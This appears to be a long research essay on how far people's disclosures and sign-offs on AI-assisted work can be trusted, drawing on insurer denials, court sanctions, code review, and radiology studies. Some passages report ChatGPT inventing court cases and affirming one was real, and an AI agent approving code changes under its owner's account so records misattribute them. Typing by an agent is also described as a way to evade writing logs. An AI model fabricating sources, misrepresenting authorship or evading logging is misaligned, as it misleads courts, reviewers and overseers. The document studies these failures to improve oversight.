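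The motive for silence is more obvious under a ban. In late 2023 the AACR prohibited reviewers from using generative AI, and the number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 that quarter. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but their figures give 26%. The number then started rising again, and the detector flagged 4.8% of reviews in 2024. Reviewers who knew about the ban couldn't disclose AI use without admitting they had broken it, while others may not have read the policy. Both kinds of reviewer look the same in the AACR's data, as do authors who conceal AI use and authors who think that polishing doesn't count.

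### Self-reports and real chat logs

Deliberate misreporting is easier to distinguish from honest error when people have less to lose by telling the truth. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave some students permission to use AI for a learning task and supplied them with ChatGPT accounts. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to the account records and by 60.9 points according to the students, so the students were fairly accurate about whether they had used it.

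Students were less accurate about what they had used AI for. Explaining concepts was the most common purpose in both the logs and the self-reports, but students reported drafting (17%) and editing (14%) less often than the logs showed. They had permission to use AI, so fear of punishment is unlikely to be the main reason. Some may still have been embarrassed to say that AI wrote for them. Others may have asked for an explanation, pasted part of it into their work and remembered the whole exchange as an explanation. A language model categorized the logs, and it may also have made mistakes.

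*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at a liberal arts college and found their answers broadly consistent with published analyses of Claude and ChatGPT logs. The researchers conclude that a wish to look good can't fully explain the answers. However, the logs came from other people, so the comparison could reveal a large distortion across the group but not whether a particular student misdescribed their own use.

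Participants in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) described how they used chatbots for subjective personal questions, then donated their chat histories. The researchers were especially interested in "oracle" uses, such as asking the AI to make a decision. When an oracle use was among a person's top three in the chat histories, that person had ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses.

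As a group, participants ranked decision-maker third among the AI's roles, but it came first in the logs. They ranked deliberator second, but it came second to last in the logs. The researchers did not count deliberator as an oracle use. This mismatch is close to the difference between saying "I made the decision with some help" and "I asked the AI to decide".

These participants willingly shared their chats, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. After seeing the analysis, 92% agreed that it described their use accurately. Many had probably misjudged their own habits, although some may have agreed because the report looked official. The study is some of the best field evidence of honest error, but asking a chatbot for personal advice, such as whether to leave a partner, is different from signing a professional opinion.

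People may not report their AI use honestly even when admitting it carries no penalty. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked paid survey takers whether they had used AI to fill in the survey and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On the platform MTurk, 38.8% said yes, and the software had already flagged 89.5% of them for copying and pasting. Nobody on Prolific said yes. The researchers suspect that some of the MTurk workers who said yes were clicking at random, so even an admission may be false.

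Rewards can distort self-reports too. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) examined the AI-use journals of students at the Politecnico di Milano, whose course encouraged them to experiment with AI as long as they reported it. Some journals were detailed and others generic. The researchers treat the journals cautiously because the students wrote them for an assessment and partly reported what they thought was acceptable. These students could have had a reason to overstate their AI use.

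### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

People declare AI use to tell an editor what the machine did. A sign-off is supposed to show that a person did something too, and the most useful record of that is often how long it took. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, denied claims. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis code on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the code wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the denial.

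Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

An average of 1.2 seconds per denial leaves time for only a few careful reviews. At that rate, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total. If it takes two minutes to look at a patient's file, the doctors could have looked at no more than 3,000 files, or 1%. Another record shows that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if this doctor had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average.

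Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple code-matching process that involves no AI and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it covers, that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of Cigna's claims, and that medical directors review the mismatches. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna said it sends these claims to a doctor for individual review, at most 50 at a time.

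The 94% isn't evidence about the doctors, because those claims never reached them. Much of the remaining dispute is about the meaning of "review". A doctor might confirm in a second or two that a diagnosis code isn't on a list and sincerely call that a review. But former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records, while regulators told ProPublica that they expected medical directors to examine those records. For nearly all of the denials, the timing refutes a claim to have examined the patient's file, but not a claim to have checked the codes.

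Appeals can also reveal mistakes. One patient, a physician, won payment for a $350 vitamin D test after an outside doctor read his records, although a second Cigna doctor had upheld the denial. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a US House committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx denials. That rate covers only people who appeal, and Cigna expected 5% to do so. If 80% of them won, at least 4% of all denials would be wrong, but we couldn't assume the same rate for the other 95%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

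### Two offices with a 99% approval rate

How often staff disagree with an AI is, on its own, very weak evidence that they are reviewing its work, although some organisations use it that way. Suppose doctors at two insurers each handle 10,000 AI recommendations a month and approve 99% of them.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations the doctors reject | 100 | 100 |
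| Wrong recommendations among those rejected | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 990 |

Suppose Insurer A has an accurate system, and its doctors read every file and catch every error. Insurer B's system is wrong ten times as often, and its doctors read none of the files but send back one in every hundred at random to make the numbers look respectable.

The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of errors reviewers catch and *f* is the share of correct recommendations they wrongly reject. For insurer A this is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, and for insurer B it is 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.01. Both come to 1%. We can't work out *e*, *c* and *f* from an approval rate alone, because it gives us one equation with three unknowns.

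Testing doctors with known errors solves most of the problem because it measures *c* directly. If each insurer adds 50 recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue, insurer A's doctors will reject all 50, and insurer B's will reject at most one in a typical test. Even a test with 20 errors can expose a complete lack of review, since a doctor who caught just 14% of errors would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time. The insurers also need to measure *f*, because a doctor who rejects everything catches every error.

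Time per case is a simpler check. If a file takes two minutes to read, 10,000 files take 333 hours, or about a month's work for two full-time doctors. If insurer A pays for only half a doctor's time that month, its account of careful review can't be true. Paying for enough time would be much weaker evidence that the account is true.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic also published a study of 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

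The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing these approvals with an automated check. But the test shows that people can approve most requests with very little scrutiny. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or find more in them to disagree with.

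### When an override rate hides the person's part

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and answered 16 questions on a form. The software combined the clerk's answers with eight facts already on file and recommended a profile. Clerks changed fewer than 4% of the recommendations.

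The clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, so some may have accepted profiles they doubted. Others adjusted the answers they entered until the software recommended the profile they wanted. In the records, these clerks agreed with the software, although they had made the decision themselves. The override rate could therefore make the clerks look more thoughtful or more passive than they were.

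A test with known errors would have been hard to run in Poland, because there was no independently correct profile to compare with. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group, without statistically analysing what people needed.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child welfare tool to show staff some risk scores that are known to have been miscalculated. Staff could consult other information and override the tool. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, giving them this freedom led to demonstrably better results.

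Overall rates can also hide large differences between cases. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A caseworker who says "I don't go by the score" could therefore be right about most of the week's cases but wrong about the one family with a very high score.

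### Who reviews AI-written code?

Software development has some of the most detailed public records of people signing off on AI work. Programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the main code. GitHub, a platform that hosts code, logs each step.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Within the same projects, though, the AI agents' requests lacked a recorded review less often than people's did (29% versus 35%). By the paper's counts, humans took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI agents' requests and 31% of people's.

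The content of the human comments differed more. In those projects, 26% of human comments on requests from AI were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with less than 2% on requests from people. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so even a recorded human review may include little evaluation of the change. A missing record is also ambiguous, because a developer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting.

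Other studies of code review also have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes by AI agents merged faster than human ones, but those from four of the five agents received more comments. Reviewers could therefore seem careless or careful, depending on whether they were judged by speed or by number of comments.

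Some reviews may be missing because projects sensibly chose to spend the time elsewhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went through without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The researchers infer that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. The share of AI changes without review also fell over time.

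*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved without comment. Yet developers did not undo or repair merged changes more often than before. The reviewers may have had little to say because the code was good, the automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes first, or there may be mistakes nobody has found yet. The company's records are consistent with all three explanations, and planting errors for reviewers to find would help to decide between them.

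An approval may not even come from the person named on it. Manji (2026), the technical lead at a London financial technology startup, studied the company's code approvals in *Who Approved This?*. From 3 October, the company's system required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main code. All 263 changes the team merged over the next two weeks met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as Manji's. Manji had made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which.

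Detailed comments did not prove that a human had read the changes either. One engineer approved eight linked changes within ten minutes, each with a review of several hundred characters. An engineer at the company told Manji that AI agents read the changes and draft such reviews, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides. "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line," the engineer said. A diff is the list of changed lines.

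That answer is more informative than GitHub's record, which shows only an approval. The same engineer had approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a figure that could be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them before anyone had fixed the figure.

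## Case reports of signed work that failed

When a signed court filing proves wrong, a judge can order the signer to explain it, question them under oath and examine the chat log. Few of the reviewers and authors in usage records face such questions. Readers can therefore use court orders, official letters and a parliamentary inquiry to compare what some signers said about their role with what others established.

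### A brief read for its "flow"

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in the federal court in Manhattan that heard the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings while Schwartz did the legal work. In March 2023, LoDuca signed a brief under penalty of perjury that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

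In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that LoDuca had signed the brief without reading any of the cases cited in it. LoDuca testified that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He had trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and there was no evidence that he had asked how Schwartz did the research.

Three months later, LoDuca could still describe how little he had checked, so his memory was not the problem. He may have thought that reading for style was enough. Castel took a harsher view and held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the brief without any inquiry into the law, whereas an inadequate inquiry might only have been unreasonable.

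Schwartz changed his account of ChatGPT's role when questioned. In an affidavit in May, he said he had used it to "supplement" his legal research. At the hearing in June, Castel asked what research it was supplementing. Schwartz replied that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on a legal database, then agreed that ChatGPT had been his research. The chat log is consistent with this admission. He first told ChatGPT to argue his client's position, then asked it for supporting cases with prompts such as "show me more cases".

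The log did not settle when Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the invented decisions was real. ChatGPT had answered yes, and in May he presented this exchange as a reason he had believed in the cases. In June, he said he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the decision was fake, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. He had submitted screenshots of the exchange without giving its date, which would have shown which account was true.

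Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and made the lawyers write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He based much of his finding of bad faith on what the lawyers did after Avianca reported that it could not find the cases. In April, for example, LoDuca signed a second sworn statement that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the fake decisions attached. The order is strong evidence that the lawyers misled the court in the spring, but it doesn't establish that Schwartz knew the cases were fake when LoDuca filed the brief.

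### Explanations that kept changing

In 2025, Heather Hersh was the only lawyer to sign a brief filed with the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had dropped its plan for an AI certificate the year before. The court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief, and asked her how she had checked it. Chief Judge Elrod wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that Hersh first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", without mentioning AI. When the court asked directly, she said she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

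The judges looked up the case summaries on the free websites Hersh had named and found none of the quotations. Two of the misstatements concerned the record of her own client's case, so summaries of other cases could not explain them. The court concluded that AI had written a substantial part, if not all, of the brief and ordered her to pay $2,500. The court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

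The court relied on the errors and Hersh's answers, not on a chat log. Its evidence that the quotations did not come from the free websites is good, but its estimate of how much AI wrote is less certain. Two of the other sources she named, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. A lawyer could conceivably think of them as ordinary legal databases and say "I used a case summary" in good faith. That is hard to believe in Hersh's case, because she couldn't point the court to any of the summaries. The judges accepted, at least provisionally, that she had not known about the errors until they told her.

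In June 2025, about three months before she filed the brief, Hersh swore in another case that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. That statement may have been true, but the steps included discussions among the firm's staff, and people can discuss diligence without checking quotations.

In *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario family case, the lawyer's first explanations put the AI use on other people. Her surname was Lee, and she had filed a written argument citing four cases. Three did not exist and the fourth contradicted her, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026). Her account then changed several times:

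- In court in May 2025, she said her office did not usually use AI but that she would have to check with her clerk, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault quotes the decision. (The Law Society Gazette reports the answer as a simple denial.)
- In a letter to the judge, she said that her staff had used AI for research and that she had failed to verify the citations.
- At a later conference with the judge, she said that a law student had prepared the document with ChatGPT, and that she had been "shocked" to learn this.
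- On 30 September, she wrote to the court again and admitted that there was no student and that she had used ChatGPT herself.

The judge accepted Lee's apology and her story about the student, and ended the contempt proceedings. He could have tested the story by asking to hear from the student. Lee later said she had lied out of "fear of the potential consequences and sheer embarrassment", according to Law360 Canada's *From hallucination to indictment*. In July 2026, a tribunal suspended her for six months.

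If the lawyer had not volunteered the September letter, the court's records would describe her as having supervised a student badly and admitted it. Other accounts that blame a junior may be false in the same way, and readers of the published decisions could not tell which ones are.

### Two judges and their staff

Judges also sign work that others have drafted. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. Between them, the rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who were not in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that each judge had signed the final ruling.

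Both judges explained themselves that October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to them. Judge Neals (2025), in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case without permission or telling anyone. Neals's chambers banned generative AI for such work, but until then had communicated the ban only verbally. Judge Wingate (2025), in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" on his order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools.

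In both accounts, the court mistakenly issued an early draft before the usual checks. Neither letter says whether the judge had read that draft. Either he read it and overlooked the errors, or the ruling went out in his name without the review that a judge's name implies.

The judges dated their letters one day apart and described the mistake in almost identical sentences, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed". They may have shared a template or had help from the same person. Both accounts could still be accurate, but they are not independent recollections.

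Wingate also had to explain an order of 1 August that had called the errors "clerical", which many readers would take to mean typing mistakes. He wrote in his letter that the word meant a failure to confirm the accuracy of certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. Someone who read only the August order would have had no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

### A denial on behalf of a police force

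A senior official who speaks for a large organisation may be even further removed from the use of AI. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group in Birmingham on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should be allowed to attend a match there. The group banned the fans. The force's report had mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

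On 1 December, a member of Parliament asked Chief Constable Craig Guildford whether the force had done an AI search and put the result into its report. Guildford answered "No, not at all", according to *Police chief admits misleading MPs after AI used*, and denied it again on 6 January. He had also told MPs that the force did not use AI, a Guardian article reports, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *West Midlands Police Reportedly Relied on Erroneous Copilot-Generated Intelligence* (2026).

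Guildford later wrote to the MPs that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot. According to the local news site This Is The Coast, he said he had "understood and been advised" that someone had found it through a Google search, and that his belief was "honestly held". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers had repeated these claims to the safety group and the committee.

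Guildford's explanation is plausible, since a chief constable would not normally do such a search himself. But he claimed knowledge he didn't have when he answered "No, not at all." He could truthfully have said, "I have been told it was a Google search." His broader statement that the force did not use AI would have required him to know the habits of everyone who worked there.

In August 2026, the IOPC, the police conduct watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took wrong information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating whether Guildford failed to ensure that the briefing was properly scrutinised. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. The evidence it gathers could show who knew about the Copilot query and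 when, which neither the briefing nor Guildford's letter can establish.

### Signing for other people's AI use

LoDuca, the two judges and Guildford all answered for someone else's use of AI. When Lee blamed her staff, the judge replied that "the proverbial buck stops with counsel", according to Cozen O'Connor's *Another Important Beware-AI Case for Lawyers*. But a signer can be responsible for a filing without knowing how colleagues produced it.

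A signer at the end of such a chain can still truthfully claim to have reviewed the work. LoDuca could have looked up every case without knowing that ChatGPT existed, and that check would have exposed the fake citations whether ChatGPT or Schwartz had made them up. But a signer who states that nobody used AI can only pass on what other people say.

Such statements become less reliable as more people contribute. Suppose five people work on a report, and each has a 10% chance of using AI without telling the person who signs it. If their choices are independent, even an honest signer's statement that nobody used AI has only a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of being true. With ten contributors, the chance falls to about 35%.

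The contributors may not know either. Neals points out that common legal research tools now contain AI that users cannot avoid, and that the tool his chambers uses to check citations contains AI. Web searches raise the same problem. In November 2026, two High Court judges in London called a Crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a non-existent case "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A junior who reports using only a web search may therefore be telling the truth, even if the work includes AI text.

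People can also take the blame for others. In February 2026, a Louisiana lawyer facing possible sanctions with three colleagues told a judge that he was solely responsible for an error-filled brief written with AI, as DeRosa (2026) reported in *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu*. If he meant that he alone had used the AI, a log could confirm it. But he may have meant that he alone should face the consequences, which the judge could reject because any colleague who signed the brief had also vouched for it.

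In an English assault case, a police officer uploaded transcripts of a mother's interviews to Copilot to produce her statement about the crime's effects, which was meant to stand for her own words. The officer's prompt asked for the "most tear-jerking" version and the highest sentence, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The mother could have agreed with everything in the statement without knowing that he had asked for maximum effect, and neither she nor a judge could have reliably inferred this from the finished text.

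### Counting the failures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list of court cases involving AI fabrications. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The earlier totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Charlotin's site and the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

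| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI made up. This is usually a fake citation, but other AI-generated arguments count too. The list excludes mere allegations, except for some rulings by judges in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It also excludes AI use that caused no such error and fake citations with no link to AI.

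Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of professionals who signed for work they hadn't checked. The list contained 239 cases involving US lawyers when Elrod consulted it in February 2026.

The number of new cases has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. This year's figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet the list had only 690 in mid-December 2025. If he assigns cases to quarters by decision date, he must have added most of the other 254 some time after they were decided, because only two weeks of the year remained. The counts for recent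 quarters will probably grow as well.

Even a complete list would be little help in estimating how often signers check their work. It would omit lawyers who catch a fake citation before filing, as well as those who file an unread draft that happens to be correct. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were in total.

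The list also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can show that a case does not exist, but it is much harder to show that an AI led a lawyer to leave out the client's best argument. Elrod writes that the problem now often involves false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases. A fall in listed cases could therefore mean that lawyers are checking more carefully, that AI makes fewer mistakes, or that its mistakes have become harder to find.

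### Answers under threat of punishment

Signers who explain a failure to a judge have a lot to lose. "I just never thought it could be made up," Schwartz testified about the cases. A lawyer who trusted ChatGPT would say that, but so would one who had grown suspicious and filed the brief anyway, so the statement is weak evidence of which he was. Judge Castel relied more on what Schwartz had done, such as searching for one of the decisions and failing to find it.

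Confessions need some caution as well, because both Castel and Elrod indicated that they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid promptly. A lawyer may admit to careless checking to avoid a finding of dishonesty, or blame an assistant to avoid admitting to carelessness or dishonesty. Admissions are better evidence when they make the speaker's position worse. Lee's September letter exposed her to new contempt proceedings, and LoDuca gained nothing obvious by testifying that he had read the brief only for style.

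In some cases the AI's role never becomes clear. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a defence lawyer had cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly, but she could not explain where they came from. She also said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

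Her statement could be false. It could also be true of the writing, even if she or someone helping her had copied a citation from an AI answer during research. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding how the citations originated, because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. A public tracker of AI incidents, run by the company Axis Intelligence, reported her denial accurately but listed generative AI as the system involved.

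## Tests of records and procedures that do not depend on recollection

The Nebraska lawyer could not explain where her two fictitious cases came from, and the court had no record of their source. A log of her research might have shown it if she had worked only in software that kept one. A log is not enough to show whether an AI changed someone's mind or whether a reviewer would notice an error. To find out, an organisation has to arrange the work so that it produces evidence of these things.

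### What a writing log can prove

In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) tested a text editor that colours each passage by its source. When a writer pastes in part of an AI's answer, the editor turns that text orange, links it to the prompt and updates a running percentage of AI-written text. If the writer rewords part of the passage, that part loses its colour and counts as the writer's own. Writers can mark text green if they think the AI influenced it. The software doesn't try to detect influence, because the project's writing experts found the automatic methods unreliable.

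Thirteen published creative writers each worked on two short stories, one in HaLLMark and one in a plain editor with the same AI. On average, AI-written text made up 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of the plain-editor stories. The writers asked for new material about equally often in both (6.3 and 5.7 prompts per story), so with HaLLMark they either used less of what they received or reworded more of it. One writer said that watching the percentage had "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

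Once writers can see the percentage, it partly reflects their efforts to lower it. Hoque and colleagues cite an Authors Guild policy that limits AI-generated text to 5% without specifying how to measure it. The average HaLLMark story would meet that limit and the average story from the plain editor would not, but a writer could also meet it by replacing the AI's adjectives.

Writers who use HaLLMark can also edit their own history, so it is unsuitable for readers who doubt them. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system that records typing, pasting, use of a built-in AI assistant and every departure from the window. The system then issues a certificate with a replay of the session and a digital signature, which lets readers detect later changes to the signed details. Zhu and colleagues checked the documentation of seven competing products and found that only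 two, from Turnitin and Grammarly, recorded AI assistance as well as typing.

A Humanly certificate can prove that someone pasted 300 words into an essay at a particular minute. But if a student copies a chatbot's answer from a phone by typing it into the essay, the log will record only that 300 words were typed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

AI agents that can operate a computer create another gap because they can do the typing. Humanly therefore includes a detector for unnatural typing rhythms. In a test, it caught 17 of 20 essays typed by an agent and flagged none of the 17 typed by people. But 17 essays are too few to show that false flags are rare, since a detector that wrongly flagged 16% of honest writers would still clear all 17 about one time in twenty (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05).

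Timing might also reveal when people copy text from a phone, since writers normally write in bursts and pause to plan. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) looks for heavy reliance on AI in such patterns, but its examples of people delegating a whole task were simulated.

If a writer works entirely within a system that records the process, a replay can quickly settle a claim of authorship. For *NIRVANA* (2026), two writing instructors watched recordings of students working with ChatGPT. One student copied most of the assignment into ChatGPT and pasted the resulting essay into the editor without further edits. Another started from a ChatGPT draft and changed only enough to make it sound like their own writing. Someone who read only the finished essays might not have been able to tell these students from one who wrote alone. But the replay doesn't show whether either student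 understood the essay.

Records of professional decisions can show how often people reject an AI's findings, but not why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.

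Later scans offer some independent evidence. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not report, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of those clots may never have existed, but treatment may have dissolved others. The simplest way to find out what radiologists would have concluded alone is to ask them before showing them the AI's answer, and knowing this would help to interpret the falling rejection rate.

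### Answering before the AI does

Festor and colleagues compared doctors' first and final doses to measure an AI's influence. Researchers call their ratio the weight of advice, and can calculate it for any numerical answer that someone gives before and after seeing the AI's:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist then changes their estimate to 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.25, so the pathologist moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the pathologist kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's.

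The ratio becomes erratic when the AI's answer is close to the pathologist's first answer. If the AI had said 21% and the pathologist had settled on 25%, the weight would be 5. If the AI had also said 20%, the ratio would be undefined, even though the AI's agreement might have stopped the pathologist from taking another look.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals make this kind of estimate for 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The researchers used a version of the ratio that always falls between 0 and 1, and it averaged 0.51. This version ignores direction, however, so a pathologist who moves from 40% to 30% when the AI's estimate is 60% scores 0.25 despite moving away from the advice.

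A second analysis avoids that problem by predicting each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's estimate, which received weights of 0.55 and 0.44. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), the pathologist followed the AI from the correct side of a 25% threshold for DNA testing to the wrong side. In another 29, the pathologist followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct side.

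Some of these changes would probably have happened without AI, because people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number. Nobody repeated the task without AI as a comparison. A second estimate may also be more accurate, and therefore closer to that of an AI that is roughly right. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts shifted towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, which is better evidence that the AI influenced them. Asking for both answers in one sitting would leave fewer other explanations.

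Many decisions are choices between options, so there is no ratio to calculate, but the first answer is still useful. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), the share of people choosing good treatment plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when one AI wrongly advised against those plans. Someone who abandons a plan after such advice may choose one the AI never mentioned. A log that records only whether the final choice matched a recommendation would not show this influence.

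### Fewer changes of mind

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's also affects how people use the AI. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image, and eight had to record their own answers first.

| | AI shown with the image | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
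| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right when the AI was right\* | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong\* | 62% | 66% |
| Right overall | 91% | 90% |

\* For findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output made 10,560 judgements and changed only 70 of them afterwards. For the other 99%, the record shows that the radiologist reached the conclusion before the AI could influence it, which supports "the judgement is mine" more strongly than any later statement could. Of the 70 changes, 65 came where the radiologist and the AI had disagreed and only five where they had agreed, so most look like responses to the AI rather than ordinary second thoughts.

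But when the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5% of their judgements, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94% right overall). They seem to have anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's. A hospital that adopts this procedure may get more truthful statements about who made the decision but lose some of the AI's benefit.

Doctors in a more recent trial were more willing to change their minds. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see an AI's opinion on difficult cases either before or after giving their own. The AI was a customised chatbot that compared the two opinions and criticised both, which may have been more persuasive than a flag on an X-ray. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on average before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. Doctors who saw the AI's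 opinion first scored 85%. That was not significantly different from 82%, but they did score significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

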